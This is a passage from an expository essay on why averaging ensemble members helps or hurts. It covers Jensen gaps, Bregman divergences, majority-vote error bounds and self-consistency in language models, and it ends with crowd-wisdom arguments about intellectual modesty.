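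They also measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. To see how much the networks actually varied from one training set to another, they divided it into 50 separate training sets of 1,000 pictures and, in another experiment, into 20 sets of 2,500. Estimates from a single set understated the variance and overstated the bias. Resampling the set, as bagging does, made both errors smaller, but the variance estimates were still too low and the bias estimates too high.

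Wood and colleagues predicted Californian house prices with decision trees. A single tree of depth eight had a mean squared error of 0.47, and bagging 30 such trees reduced it to 0.35. Bagging trees of unlimited depth gave 0.30, and a random forest, which also limits each split to a random subset of features, gave 0.28. Adding trees left the average bias and average variance unchanged, so all the improvement from adding them came from growing disagreement. In large ensembles of trees of unlimited depth, disagreement cancelled almost all of the average variance.

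That would imply a correlation near zero between trees in the same ensemble. But each trial in the experiment used a random 90% of the same training data, so any two trials shared most of their cases. The bias estimates therefore probably include much of the variance between training sets.

### Averaging probabilities or log-probabilities

Under log loss the gap depends on the outcome, so the doctor can no longer tell before the biopsy how much she will gain. Averaging the three models' probabilities reduces the log loss by 0.096 if the lesion is malignant and by 0.276 if it is benign.

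The two numbers depend only on the probabilities that the models gave to what happened. The average loss is minus the mean of the logarithms of these probabilities, which equals minus the logarithm of their geometric mean (the $M$-th root of their product). The ensemble loss is minus the logarithm of their arithmetic mean. The gap is therefore the logarithm of the ratio of the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean. For a malignant lesion, this is $\ln(0.6/0.545) = 0.096$. For a benign one, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and the gap is $\ln(0.4/0.304) = 0.276$. The second gap is larger because these probabilities differ more in proportion. The largest is seven times the smallest, compared with three times for a malignant lesion.

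The doctor could average the logarithms of the probabilities instead. For each possible outcome $k$ she takes the geometric mean of the models' probabilities, and then divides by a normalising constant $Z$ so that the results add up to 1:

$$\bar p(k) = \frac1Z \prod_i p_i(k)^{1/M}, \qquad Z = \sum_k \prod_i p_i(k)^{1/M}.$$

With two classes, this is the same as averaging the log-odds. Taking minus the logarithm of $\bar p$ at the true outcome $y$ gives

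$$-\ln \bar p(y) = \frac1M\sum_i \big(-\ln p_i(y)\big) + \ln Z.$$

The left side is the ensemble loss and the sum on the right is the average loss, so the gap is $-\ln Z$, which does not depend on $y$. The gap is never negative, because a geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean and the arithmetic means add up to 1, so $Z$ is at most 1. Heskes derived this result in the 1990s in *Selecting weighting factors in logarithmic opinion pools* and pointed out that it is the counterpart of Krogh and Vedelsby's result for squared error. For the lesion, the geometric means are 0.545 and 0.304, so $Z = 0.849$ and the gap is 0.164 whatever the biopsy shows.

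| Outcome | Average log loss | Averaging probabilities: loss | Gap | Averaging log-probabilities: loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 0.607 | 0.511 | 0.096 | 0.443 | 0.164 |
| Benign | 1.192 | 0.916 | 0.276 | 1.028 | 0.164 |

Neither method is always better. Averaging log-probabilities gives a prediction of 0.642 instead of 0.6, which lowers the loss if the lesion is malignant and raises it if the lesion is benign. This method has the lower expected loss if more than about 62% of such lesions are malignant.

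Averaging log-probabilities also means that if one member assigns an outcome zero probability, so does the ensemble, whatever the others predict. The two models in the earlier melanoma example both gave melanoma 0.6 but put the other 0.4 on different benign diagnoses. Each model gave one benign diagnosis zero probability, so averaging their log-probabilities rules out both and leaves melanoma with a probability of 1. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which is a far more sensible summary of two unsure models. Heskes argues that ruling out outcomes in this way is a drawback only if the individual probabilities are careless, but careful probabilities are a demanding requirement for neural networks, which are often overconfident. Abe and colleagues note that most deep ensembles still average probabilities.

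### Other losses

Squared error with plain averaging and log loss with averaged log-probabilities are two cases of one pattern. Both losses are Bregman divergences for outcomes of 0 or 1, and Bregman divergences all have the form

$$\ell(y,p) = \varphi(y) - \varphi(p) - \varphi'(p)\,(y-p),$$

where $\varphi$ is a strictly convex function. The loss is the vertical distance, at the outcome $y$, between the curve of $\varphi$ and its tangent at the prediction $p$. Choosing $\varphi(p) = p^2$ gives squared error, and $\varphi(p) = p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$ gives log loss.

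When we multiply out the formula, the outcome and the prediction appear together in only one term, $-y\,\varphi'(p)$. If we average the members on the scale of $\varphi'$, so that

$$\varphi'(\bar p) = \frac1M\sum_i \varphi'(p_i),$$

this term is the same in the ensemble loss as in the average loss. It cancels when we subtract one from the other, and the gap no longer depends on $y$. Wood and colleagues call this way of averaging the centroid combiner. For squared error $\varphi'(p)$ is $2p$, so the members are averaged directly, and for log loss it is the log-odds. The gap then equals the average of $\ell(\bar p, p_i)$, the loss that the members would have if the ensemble's prediction were the outcome.

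Wood and colleagues combine this with a bias-variance decomposition that Pfau worked out for the same family in *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences* (2025), first circulated in 2013. Their result is

$$\text{expected ensemble loss} = \text{noise} + \text{average bias} + \text{average variance} - \text{diversity},$$

where diversity is the expected value of the gap. The bias and variance are those of the individual members, measured with the loss itself. If all the members come from one recipe, the ensemble has the same bias as a single member, and its variance is lower by exactly the diversity. Diversity therefore can't exceed the average variance. The formula also makes clear that a change in training that raises diversity helps only if it doesn't raise the bias and variance by more.

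Each loss has its own average. This table shows the combined forecast when two models predict 2 and 8.

| Loss | Centroid combiner | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Arithmetic mean | 5 |
| Poisson loss, used for counts | Geometric mean | 4 |
| Itakura–Saito loss, used for positive quantities | Harmonic mean | 3.2 |

The choice of mean can determine whether averaging helps. The Itakura–Saito loss, $y/p - \ln(y/p) - 1$, depends only on the ratio of the outcome to the prediction, and it is not convex in $p$. Suppose the outcome is 1 and two models predict 4 and 20. Their average loss is 1.34. The arithmetic mean of the predictions is 12, with a loss of 1.57, so it does worse on average than picking one of the models at random. The harmonic mean is 6.67, with a loss of 1.05, which is lower than the average loss.

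Under log loss, averaging probabilities and averaging log-probabilities both do no worse than the average loss, but they affect the bias differently. The bias is the distance from the true probabilities to the recipe's central prediction, which is the renormalised average of the log-probabilities of all the networks it could produce. Averaging log-probabilities keeps this central prediction the same, while averaging probabilities changes it. *Understanding the bias-variance tradeoff of Bregman divergences* (2022) concludes that lowering the variance while keeping the bias constant in general requires something other than the plain mean of the probabilities.

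Keeping the bias constant is not obviously desirable, though. Gupta and colleagues show that averaging probabilities can raise or lower the bias, and in their experiments the bias fell. They suggest this reduction may partly explain why ensembles of classifiers work so well. Even when the bias rises, convexity ensures that the variance falls by at least as much. Wood and colleagues claim only that the centroid combiner gives a gap one can compute without the label, not that it predicts better than other averages.

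They left open which losses have a decomposition of this kind. Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, answers the question for continuous losses that are zero only when the prediction equals the outcome. The loss must be a Bregman divergence, possibly after a change of scale. Absolute error does not meet this condition. This fits the earlier temperature example, where the gain from averaging the same three forecasts depended on the true temperature.

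### Bounds from curvature

When there is no exact formula that avoids the outcome, the variance of the predictions can still give limits on the gap. These depend on how sharply the loss curves. If the second derivative of the loss stays between $c_{\min}$ and $c_{\max}$ over the range of the predictions, then

$$\tfrac12\,c_{\min}\operatorname{Var}(p) \;\le\; \text{average loss} - \text{ensemble loss} \;\le\; \tfrac12\,c_{\max}\operatorname{Var}(p).$$

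This follows from the tangent argument for Jensen's inequality, with a parabola in place of the straight line. Squared error has a second derivative of 2 everywhere, so both limits equal the variance. The second derivative of log loss is $1/p^2$, where $p$ is the probability of the true outcome. For the malignant lesion, this ranges from 1.23 at $p = 0.9$ to 11.1 at $p = 0.3$, which gives limits of 0.037 and 0.333. The true gap, 0.096, lies between them, but the limits are too far apart to establish much more than that the gap is positive.

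Ortega, Cabañas and Masegosa (2021), in *Diversity and Generalization in Neural Network Ensembles*, put several results of this kind into one formula:

$$\text{ensemble loss} \le \alpha\,(\text{average loss} - D).$$

Here $D$ is a variance across the members, averaged over cases. For squared error, $\alpha = 1$ and the two sides are equal. For log loss with averaged probabilities, $\alpha$ is also 1, and $D$ is the variance of the probabilities given to the true outcome, divided by twice the square of the largest of them. On the malignant lesion this is $0.06/(2 \times 0.81) = 0.037$, the lower limit given earlier, and on a benign one it is 0.061. Because $D$ for log loss depends on the true outcome, computing it requires labelled cases. For the classification error of a majority vote, $\alpha$ is 4, which makes the bound much weaker.

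For losses with a continuous second derivative, Audhkhasi and colleagues approximate the gap by a measure of the members' spread around the ensemble's prediction, plus a correction that grows with the variation in the loss's curvature and with the members' squared distance from the truth. The approximation is good when all the members are nearly right and least reliable when several are far off, which is when a developer would most like to know how much averaging has helped.

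## What the inequality does not promise: the best member and classification error

For the malignant lesion, averaging the three models' predictions gave a squared error of 0.16, which is lower than the average loss of 0.22 but higher than model A's 0.01. The results so far compare an ensemble's loss with the average loss of its members, and they don't imply that the ensemble beats its best member. Most of these results also require a convex loss, so they don't apply to classification error.

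### The best member

In *Agree to Disagree*, Wang and Wang (2025) write that the average loss "has no practical meaning" and that an ensemble is useful only if it outperforms all of its members. In their view, the Jensen gap therefore can't explain why deep ensembles work. They distinguish three gaps, each equal to some other loss minus the ensemble loss.

| Gap | Loss from which to subtract the ensemble loss | Sign |
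|---|---|---|
| Jensen gap | The members' average loss on one input | Never negative for a convex loss |
| Lower gap | The loss of the best member on that input | Never positive for a monotonic loss |
| Global gap | The mean loss over all inputs of the best single member | Either, without further assumptions |

A monotonic loss moves in only one direction as the prediction increases. Log loss and the Brier score are both monotonic in the probability given to the true outcome, because they always fall as that probability rises. An average of probabilities can't exceed the highest of them, so the member that gave the true outcome the highest probability has a loss no greater than the ensemble's, and the lower gap is never positive. For the malignant lesion this member is model A, and the lower gap is $0.01 - 0.16 = -0.15$.

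Temperature forecasts are different because they can fall on both sides of the true value. If the true temperature is 22 degrees, forecasts of 21 and 23 are each off by one degree, but their average is correct.

An ensemble of classifiers can still beat every member over a whole dataset, because the best member changes from one input to the next. Suppose that models A and C swap predictions on a second malignant lesion, so that A gives it a probability of 0.3 and C gives it 0.9. Each model then has squared errors of 0.01 and 0.49, with a mean of 0.25. Their averaged prediction is 0.6 for both lesions, with a squared error of 0.16. The ensemble therefore has a lower mean error than either model, although a different model beats it on each lesion.

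Whether this happens depends on two quantities. Call the amount by which the best member's loss falls below the average loss its lead. With all losses averaged over the dataset, the ensemble loss is the average loss minus the Jensen gap, so

$$\underbrace{\text{best member's loss} - \text{ensemble loss}}_{\text{global gap}} = \text{Jensen gap} - \text{lead}.$$

The ensemble beats all its members exactly when the Jensen gap is larger than the lead. In the two-lesion example, the Jensen gap is 0.09 and the lead is zero. If model A had instead given 0.9 to both lesions and C had given 0.3 to both, the gap would still be 0.09, but A's lead would be 0.24. The doctor would then do better using A alone, if she knew it was the better model.

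### Does the average loss mean anything?

She usually doesn't know, and neither does a developer who deploys the only network she has trained. Both should expect the average loss, so it has a practical meaning. To get the best member's loss instead, the developer would have to train several networks, find the best one on labelled data, and hope that it is still the best on new cases.

Wang and Wang also object that if the Jensen gap explained why ensembles succeed, it would be a reason to average any group of models, which they call "trivially false". But the inequality only implies that averaging a group is at least as good as picking one of its models at random. This holds even for one excellent model and nine terrible ones, though anyone who can identify the excellent model should use it alone.

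They then show that deep ensembles do beat all their members under a condition they call distributional equivalence. Each network gives a probability to the true class of every image in a test set, and the condition holds when these probabilities have the same distribution for every network that the recipe produces, even though the networks disagree about individual images. Models A and C satisfy it when they swap places, since each gives the truth 0.9 once and 0.3 once.

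Wang and Wang tested the condition by training 3,000 networks, 100 for each combination of two architectures, five widths and three collections of images. In one set of 100, they compared all 4,950 pairs on 1,000 test images, and a standard statistical test found a significant difference in hardly any of the pairs. But a test on 1,000 images can miss small differences. Wang and Wang acknowledge that with many more images the test would detect differences too small to matter, so they also measured the distances between the distributions and found them to be very small. The condition therefore seems to hold approximately for these networks.

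If Wang and Wang's condition holds exactly, all the networks have the same mean loss over the dataset, for any loss that depends only on the probability of the true class. The best member is then no better than the average member, so the global gap equals the Jensen gap. The condition and Jensen's inequality together give the result that Wang and Wang wanted.

Their abstract instead states that Jensen's inequality is not responsible for the effectiveness of deep ensembles. However, their theorem assumes a convex loss, and a step in its printed proof applies Jensen's inequality across the inputs in the wrong direction. The theorem is still true, and can be proved by applying the inequality to each input separately, averaging over the inputs, and using the members' equal losses. They also treat the improvement from adding members as unrelated to the Jensen gap, although Mattei and Garreau's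 leave-one-out argument derives that improvement from convexity.

### How much better is the best seed?

Other evidence suggests that networks trained with the same recipe are about equally good. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 networks on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed. Their mean accuracy was 94.42%, and the best and worst networks differed by 1.4 percentage points. He split the test images into two halves. The quarter of the networks that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the best network on the first half was not above average on the second. Nearly all the apparent difference in quality was therefore luck with the particular test images.

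Jordan measured accuracy rather than log loss, and he found exceptions. Seeds made a real difference when he stopped training early, when he fine-tuned a large language model by an unstable procedure, and when the test images came from a different distribution than the training images. In those cases the best member may really be better than the others, and a developer with suitable labelled data could identify it.

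The Jensen gap can also be so small that a member only modestly better than average matches or beats the ensemble. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, trained ensembles of five networks on data such as molecules and citation networks, where each prediction draws on neighbouring points in a graph. On classification tasks, the ensembles gave the true labels less than 1% more probability than a single network, compared with roughly 20% in well-known studies of image classifiers. The Jensen gap was close to zero because the members gave almost the same predictions. The differences between seeds were larger than the gap, and the best single networks sometimes matched or beat the ensemble's log loss.

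Vieira and colleagues suggest that picking the best of several seeds on validation data might keep most of the benefit while deploying only one network. Jordan's experiment is a good reason to check on fresh data first that the chosen seed is better.

### Predicting a large ensemble from two networks

Wang and Wang's most useful result is probably a way to forecast how good a very large ensemble would be after training only two networks. For squared error it follows from the variance of an average. Suppose the members are independent draws from one recipe, and let $L_M$ be the expected loss of an ensemble of $M$ members. If their predictions have variance $v$, averaged over the test cases, then

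$$L_M = L_\infty + \frac{v}{M},$$

where $L_\infty$ is the loss of an ensemble with unlimited members. This gives $L_1 = L_\infty + v$ and $L_2 = L_\infty + v/2$. Doubling the second and subtracting the first removes the variance:

$$L_\infty = 2L_2 - L_1.$$

In the earlier example with noise of 0.16, bias of 0.04 and variance of 0.06, a single network has an expected loss of 0.26 and a pair has 0.23. The formula gives $2 \times 0.23 - 0.26 = 0.20$, which is the noise plus the bias.

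A developer with two trained networks can estimate $L_1$ by their average loss on labelled test cases and $L_2$ by the loss of their averaged prediction. If the networks' errors on a case are $e_1$ and $e_2$, the estimate for that case simplifies to

$$2\left(\frac{e_1+e_2}{2}\right)^2 - \frac{e_1^2+e_2^2}{2} = e_1 e_2.$$

So the estimated loss of the unlimited ensemble is the mean product of the two networks' errors. For errors that the networks make independently, the positive and negative products cancel over many cases. The remaining loss comes from the error the two networks share and the noise in the outcomes, and adding more members would not remove either.

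The product for one lesion is an unreliable estimate. Models A and C have errors of −0.1 and −0.7 on the malignant lesion, so their product is 0.07, but another pair could easily have errors of opposite signs and a negative product. The estimate is much steadier over a whole test set. Wang and Wang computed an equivalent formula for every pair among 100 networks and found that it closely predicted the Brier scores of large ensembles.

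The formula also works if every pair of members has the same correlation, in which case $L_\infty$ includes the correlated part of the variance. When applied to two models trained with different seeds on one set of photographs, it predicts the loss of a large ensemble trained on the same photographs.

For log loss, the excess over $L_\infty$ is only approximately proportional to $1/M$, and Wang and Wang found that their approximation was slightly off for the smallest ensembles. Doubling the two-network loss and subtracting the one-network loss relies on those ensembles, so it gives only a rough estimate of $L_\infty$.

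### Classification error

Suppose the original lesion turns out to be benign. Models A and B gave malignancy probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, so they are wrong, while model C, with 0.3, is right. A doctor who picks one model at random has a two-in-three chance of a wrong diagnosis, but if she averages all three, she gets 0.6 and is certain to be wrong.

Jensen's inequality fails here because classification error is a step function, which is not convex. For a benign lesion, the error is 0 for predictions below 0.5 and 1 for predictions above it. The chord between model C's prediction and model A's rises from 0 to 1, and its height is 0.5 at their average prediction of 0.6. The error at 0.6 is 1, so the graph lies above the chord, which cannot happen with a convex function.

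Averaging can still be the better choice over many lesions. If 80% of the lesions with these three predictions are malignant, a model picked at random is wrong $0.8 \times \tfrac13 + 0.2 \times \tfrac23 = 40\%$ of the time, and the average is wrong only 20% of the time. If only 20% were malignant, the average would be wrong 80% of the time and a randomly picked model 60% of the time. Averaging gives the same answer for all such lesions, so it makes fewer errors than a random pick if that answer is usually right.

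Ensembles of classifiers can also take a majority vote. Mattei and Garreau point out that this is a form of averaging in which each member's prediction is 0 or 1 instead of a probability. Voting and averaging the probabilities can give different answers. If three models give probabilities of malignancy of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, the majority vote is benign, but the average probability is 0.57, which gives a prediction of malignant.

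### At most twice as many mistakes

A majority vote can do worse than its average member, but there is a limit to how much worse. Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, give a short proof. Let $W$ be the proportion of members that are wrong on a particular case. If more than half of the members are right, the vote is right, so a wrong vote requires $W \ge 1/2$, or equivalently $2W \ge 1$. Counting a wrong vote as 1 and a right one as 0, we have on every case

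$$\text{error of the vote} \le 2W.$$

The mean of $W$ over all cases is the members' average error rate, so averaging both sides shows that the vote's error rate is at most twice that rate. If the members are wrong 5% of the time on average, the vote is wrong at most 10% of the time. *How many classifiers do we need?* (2024) traces this bound to work by McAllester in 1998.

No factor smaller than 2 works for every ensemble. Suppose that 50 of 101 models are perfect and the other 51 all misdiagnose the same 10% of patients. The average error rate is about 5%, but the 51 models are a majority, so the vote also misdiagnoses 10%. With only three models and two possible diagnoses, the vote is wrong only when at least two models are wrong, so its error rate is at most 1.5 times the average.

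These examples depend on the models making the same mistakes. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes three models with independent errors, each wrong with probability $p$. Their majority vote is wrong with probability $3p^2 - 2p^3$, which is smaller than $p$ whenever $p$ is between zero and one half. If each model is wrong 20% of the time, the vote is wrong 10.4% of the time. But if the models are worse than guessing, voting increases the error even when their errors are independent. At an error rate of 60%, the vote is wrong 64.8% of the time.

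Theisen and colleagues looked for a weaker condition than independence that would still make voting safe. Let $W$ be the fraction of members that are wrong on a case. When $W$ is below one half, voting instead of picking a member at random reduces the chance of an error by $W$. When $W$ is above one half, the vote is at worst certain to be wrong, so voting increases the chance of an error by at most $1 - W$. If 40% of the members are wrong on one case and 60% on another, the reduction and the largest possible increase are both 0.4, so at worst they cancel.

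Their condition, which they call competence, ensures that the gains at least offset the losses, so the vote's error rate can't exceed the average error rate. It requires that, for every $t$ between 0 and $1/2$, cases where the proportion of wrong members is at least $t$ but below one half are at least as common as cases where it is between one half and $1 - t$. They checked the condition on test data for random forests and several kinds of neural network, including on deliberately corrupted images, and it nearly always held. The exceptions were two of the seven language tasks, where the violations were small and possibly due to chance. So votes seem to rarely do worse than their average member over a whole test set, though they often do worse on individual cases.

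The factor of two holds for votes but not for averaged probabilities, which most deep ensembles use. Suppose nine models give a malignant lesion a probability of 0.52 and a tenth gives it 0.01. The tenth model pulls the average down to 0.469, so the ensemble misclassifies the lesion even though only one of its ten members does, and its error is ten times the average error.

For averaged probabilities, convex losses give a different bound on the error rate. With two classes, if the ensemble's probability is on the wrong side of 0.5, its squared error is at least 0.25. Its error rate is therefore at most four times its Brier score, and its Brier score is no higher than the average of its members' scores. If the members' Brier scores average 0.03, the ensemble is wrong at most 12% of the time.

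### Good ensembles improve and bad ones get worse

With a convex loss, adding independent members from the same recipe never increases the expected loss. Mattei and Garreau show that with other losses, the effect depends on the ensemble's limiting prediction. This is the mean prediction over all the members the recipe could produce, and the ensemble's average approaches it as the ensemble grows.

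For a smooth loss, the outcome depends on how the loss curves at this limiting prediction. If the limit is $m$ and the members are independent with variance $v$, a large ensemble of $K$ members has an expected loss of approximately

$$L(m) + \frac{L''(m)\,v}{2K}.$$

Where the loss curves upwards, the second term is positive, so the loss falls towards $L(m)$ as the ensemble grows. Where it curves downwards, the second term is negative, so the loss rises towards $L(m)$. This approximation can't rule out small fluctuations along the way, so Mattei and Garreau used a more precise one to prove that, from some size onwards, every additional member lowers the loss in the first case and raises it in the second.

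Several losses in machine learning curve upwards in some places and downwards in others. The sigmoid loss is a smooth, S-shaped version of classification error that curves upwards where the predicted class is right and downwards where it is wrong. Some losses for numerical predictions flatten out for large errors, so that a few outliers don't dominate training. These losses curve upwards near the true value and downwards far from it.

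Even a proper scoring rule can give a loss that is not convex. The spherical score is the probability given to the true outcome divided by $\sqrt{p^2 + (1-p)^2}$, and subtracting it from 1 gives a loss. The score rewards honest forecasts, but for a benign lesion the loss is concave when the predicted probability of malignancy is above about 0.64. If two models give such a lesion probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, their average loss is 0.748, while their averaged prediction of 0.8 has a higher loss of 0.757.

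The graph of classification error is flat except for one jump, so it has no curvature. The effect of adding members is easiest to see with votes. Suppose each member has a fixed chance of classifying a particular image correctly, independently of the others.

| Members voting | Vote right, if each member is right 70% of the time | Vote right, if each member is right 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
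| 1 | 70.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 16.3% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 7.8% |

A vote among more members matches their usual answer more reliably. This helps with images that most members get right, but it removes the occasional correct answer that a smaller vote reaches by luck on images that most of them get wrong.

The table leaves out even numbers of members because their votes can tie, a problem Condorcet noticed in 1785 when he studied juries. If a tie counts as a mistake, two members who are each right 70% of the time give a correct vote only 49% of the time, and four give one 65% of the time. Breaking ties with a coin toss restores these figures to 70% and 78.4%, so the second and fourth members don't improve accuracy. Averaged probabilities rarely equal exactly 0.5, and Mattei and Garreau prove the same pattern for them under suitable assumptions about their distribution.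 As a large ensemble grows, it keeps improving on a case if the prediction it converges to is right, and keeps getting worse if that prediction gives the true class the lowest probability.

### The melanoma experiment

Mattei and Garreau's melanoma task shows this happening with real images. They trained their network on 1,548 tiny images and tested it on 443 others. As they averaged over more dropout masks, the log loss fell for all images, but accuracy rose for images that the limiting prediction got right and fell for those it got wrong. These two changes roughly offset each other, so accuracy over the whole test set had no clear trend. The sigmoid loss also fell for the images that the limiting prediction got right and rose for the others.

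Averaging can lower both the log loss and the accuracy on the misclassified images. Suppose three masks give an image of a melanoma probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.06 of being a melanoma. Only the first mask classifies the image correctly, and the average of 0.32 misclassifies it, so accuracy falls from one third to zero. The log loss also falls, from an average of 1.51 across the masks to 1.14 for the averaged prediction, because most of the 1.51 comes from the third mask's very confident mistake, which averaging removes.

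A developer can't use the split between the two groups to decide when to average, because she would need the true diagnosis to know which group an image belongs to. But she can choose which loss matters for her purpose. If doctors will act on the probabilities, a larger ensemble is a safe choice on average. If they will see only the predicted class, she should measure accuracy at different ensemble sizes.

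### Votes among a language model's answers

The same thing happens in self-consistency, a method in which the ensemble members are random answers from one language model to the same question, and the user takes the most common answer. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) proves that, as the number of answers grows, the vote's chance of being right approaches 1 if the correct answer is the model's most likely one, and 0 if some wrong answer is more likely. If the model gives the correct answer 20% of the time and a particular wrong one 50% of the time, the theorem implies that a vote among 64 answers has at most a 1.4% chance of being right.

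In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured how often voting is less likely to be right than a single answer. The study drew at least 64 answers per question from each of two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, on 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting lowered the chance of being right on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Overall accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a minority of large gains outweighed many smaller losses. Voting can raise the chance of being right on a question from 40% to nearly 100%, but a question that the model gets right 20% of the time has only 20 points to lose.

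Someone who knew for each question whether to vote or to take a single answer could have reached about 46% accuracy with Qwen. Bahuguna tried to get some of this improvement with a rule that took eight answers, accepted the most common one if at least three quarters of them agreed, and otherwise voted among 64. The rule was almost exactly as accurate as always voting among 64, though it needed fewer answers. Even on the questions where the answers agreed most, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. On many of these questions the model was repeating the same mistake, so more votes could not correct it and high agreement did not reveal it.

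## Whether the inequality is a reason to average people's opinions

The convexity proof doesn't depend on where the predictions come from, so it applies to people's opinions as well as to the outputs of neural networks. Some writers have concluded from it that a person who disagrees with others should move towards the group's average, but the mathematics supports only part of that advice.

### The Diversity Prediction Theorem

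In an article on diversity in organisations, Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, states the squared-error identity for a crowd of people:

$$\text{collective error} = \text{average individual error} - \text{prediction diversity}.$$

Page calls this the Diversity Prediction Theorem. It is Krogh and Vedelsby's ambiguity decomposition with people as the ensemble members, and "prediction diversity" is the variance of their predictions.

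Page's example uses seven experts who predicted the order in which American football teams would pick new players in the 2005 NFL draft. For each of the first twelve players picked, Page squared the difference between the predicted and actual positions, then added up the squares for each expert. The totals ranged from 75 to 235, with an average of 137.3. The diversity was 102.9, so the averaged prediction had an error of 34.4. That was lower than every expert's total, though Page notes that this will not always happen.

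Page concludes that diversity "matters just as much as individual ability". The two terms have equal weight in the equation, but, as with neural networks, raising diversity often raises the average individual error too. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) points out that the more diverse of two crowds is guaranteed to be more accurate only if both have the same average error. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) calls the roles of ability and diversity asymmetric. If every individual is exactly right, the crowd is too, but no amount of diversity can guarantee that the crowd is exactly right.

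### The argument for modesty

In *The Error of Crowds*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) describes and attacks an argument for intellectual modesty based on this identity. Whenever people disagree, the squared error of their average estimate is lower than the average of their individual squared errors. According to this argument, someone who keeps her own estimate therefore needs a reason to think she is better than average. Most people believe that about themselves, so her confidence is poor evidence, and she should compromise.

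If someone has no idea where she stands in the group, keeping her own estimate is like picking a member at random, and by Jensen's inequality the average prediction does at least as well in expectation. Like the best model in an ensemble, she beats the crowd only if her loss is below the members' average loss by more than the diversity. The best draft expert's loss was 62.3 below the average and the diversity was 102.9, so even that expert would have done better by adopting the crowd's prediction.

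However, people often know something about how their knowledge compares with other people's. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post recalled scoring 85 on a chemistry exam when the class average was about 42, but admitted they knew so little about sport that it would be sensible to defer to others on the score of a game.

*When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) allows for this kind of knowledge. It defines a crowd as wise if a weighted average of its judgments has an expected squared error no higher than that of a member drawn at random, where the draw can favour the more skilled members. The plain average sometimes fails this test, but there is always a set of weights, chosen in advance, that passes it. The probabilities of the draw can serve as the weights, as with weighted ensembles of models, so someone who would trust herself over a colleague seven times in ten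 can give her own estimate a weight of 0.7.

A crowd can be wise in this sense without being accurate. Davis-Stober and colleagues reanalysed a study of sports betting in which the experimenters had manipulated the betting information to make people's predictions more biased. The crowd was not particularly accurate, but it did better than its individual members.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky objects first that the identity is a tautology. It holds for experts' forecasts of a stock index, but it would also hold if someone weighed the experts in pounds and treated the results as estimates of the price of oil in dollars. He thinks a real argument for modesty would rest on Aumann's agreement theorem. Unlike the identity, that theorem makes assumptions about how people form their beliefs, since it concerns people who reason as Bayesians and know each other's opinions.

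This is correct, but the comparison still holds. The experts' average body weight would be a better estimate of the oil price, in expected squared error, than the weight of an expert picked at random, though both would be useless. The tautology gives no reason to think that the average is close to the truth. When the average of a crowd's guesses almost exactly matches the number of beans in a jar, the remarkable fact is that the overestimates and underestimates nearly cancel, which no inequality explains.

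His next objection concerns the choice of loss. A professor tells a class that all their estimates missed the true value in the same direction, without saying which. The professor will deduct the square root of each student's error from their grade. Two students with errors of 1 and 9 would lose 1 and 3, a mean of 2. If both adopt the average of their estimates, the error is 5 and each loses $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$. Averaging raises their mean deduction because the square root is concave, which reverses Jensen's inequality.

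The professor's announcement matters because errors on opposite sides can cancel. Students with errors of −4 and 4 lose 2 marks each, but the average of their answers is exactly right. Even when errors fall on opposite sides, averaging can lose more marks under this loss. Students with errors of −1 and 16 lose 1 and 4 marks, a mean of 2.5, while the average of their answers has an error of 7.5 and would lose 2.74.

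Yudkowsky then asks whether the students should talk to each other before revising their answers. If talking were only a way of averaging, they would do better not to listen to each other. But most people would expect them to benefit from talking, since one of them might spot the trap in the question. The benefit must therefore come from something other than convexity, such as the reasons and evidence that people share.

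Shared information can also make a crowd's average less accurate. Mind Matters (2020) describes a class in which Treynor asked students to guess the number of jelly beans in a jar. After the first guesses, he advised them to allow for the air space at the top and the thinness of the plastic. Their average rose from 871 to 979.2, which was 15% too high. Treynor thought his cautions had caused "some shared error to creep into the estimates".

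### Averaging probabilities instead of estimates

In the comments, a defender of modesty replied that Yudkowsky had averaged the wrong things. The students made their estimates before they heard about the trap or the penalty, so the average reflects neither. According to the defender, people should average their probability distributions instead, and then each should choose the action with the lowest expected loss.

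Suppose one student is sure the answer is 101 and another is sure it is 109. Averaging their distributions gives each answer a probability of one half. Under squared error, the best single answer is 105. Under the square-root penalty, 105 has an expected loss of 2, while 101 and 109 each have an expected loss of $\tfrac12\sqrt8 \approx 1.41$. Someone who held the averaged beliefs would therefore give one of the two original answers under this penalty, which removes the conflict with Yudkowsky's example.

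Averaging probabilities also gives the same result whether people describe a square field by its side or its area. If they average their estimates, the result depends on which one they use. For example, if two people estimate the side as 10 and 20 metres, the average is 15 metres, which gives an area of 225 square metres, but averaging their estimates of the area, 100 and 400 square metres, gives 250.

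Yudkowsky accepted this as a defence of modesty, but not as a defence of the argument from the squared-error identity. He considered log loss the natural loss for probabilities and acknowledged that Jensen's inequality applies to it. He thought the real issue was still whether a person who keeps her own opinion is like a randomly chosen member of the group.

### Convex losses for beliefs

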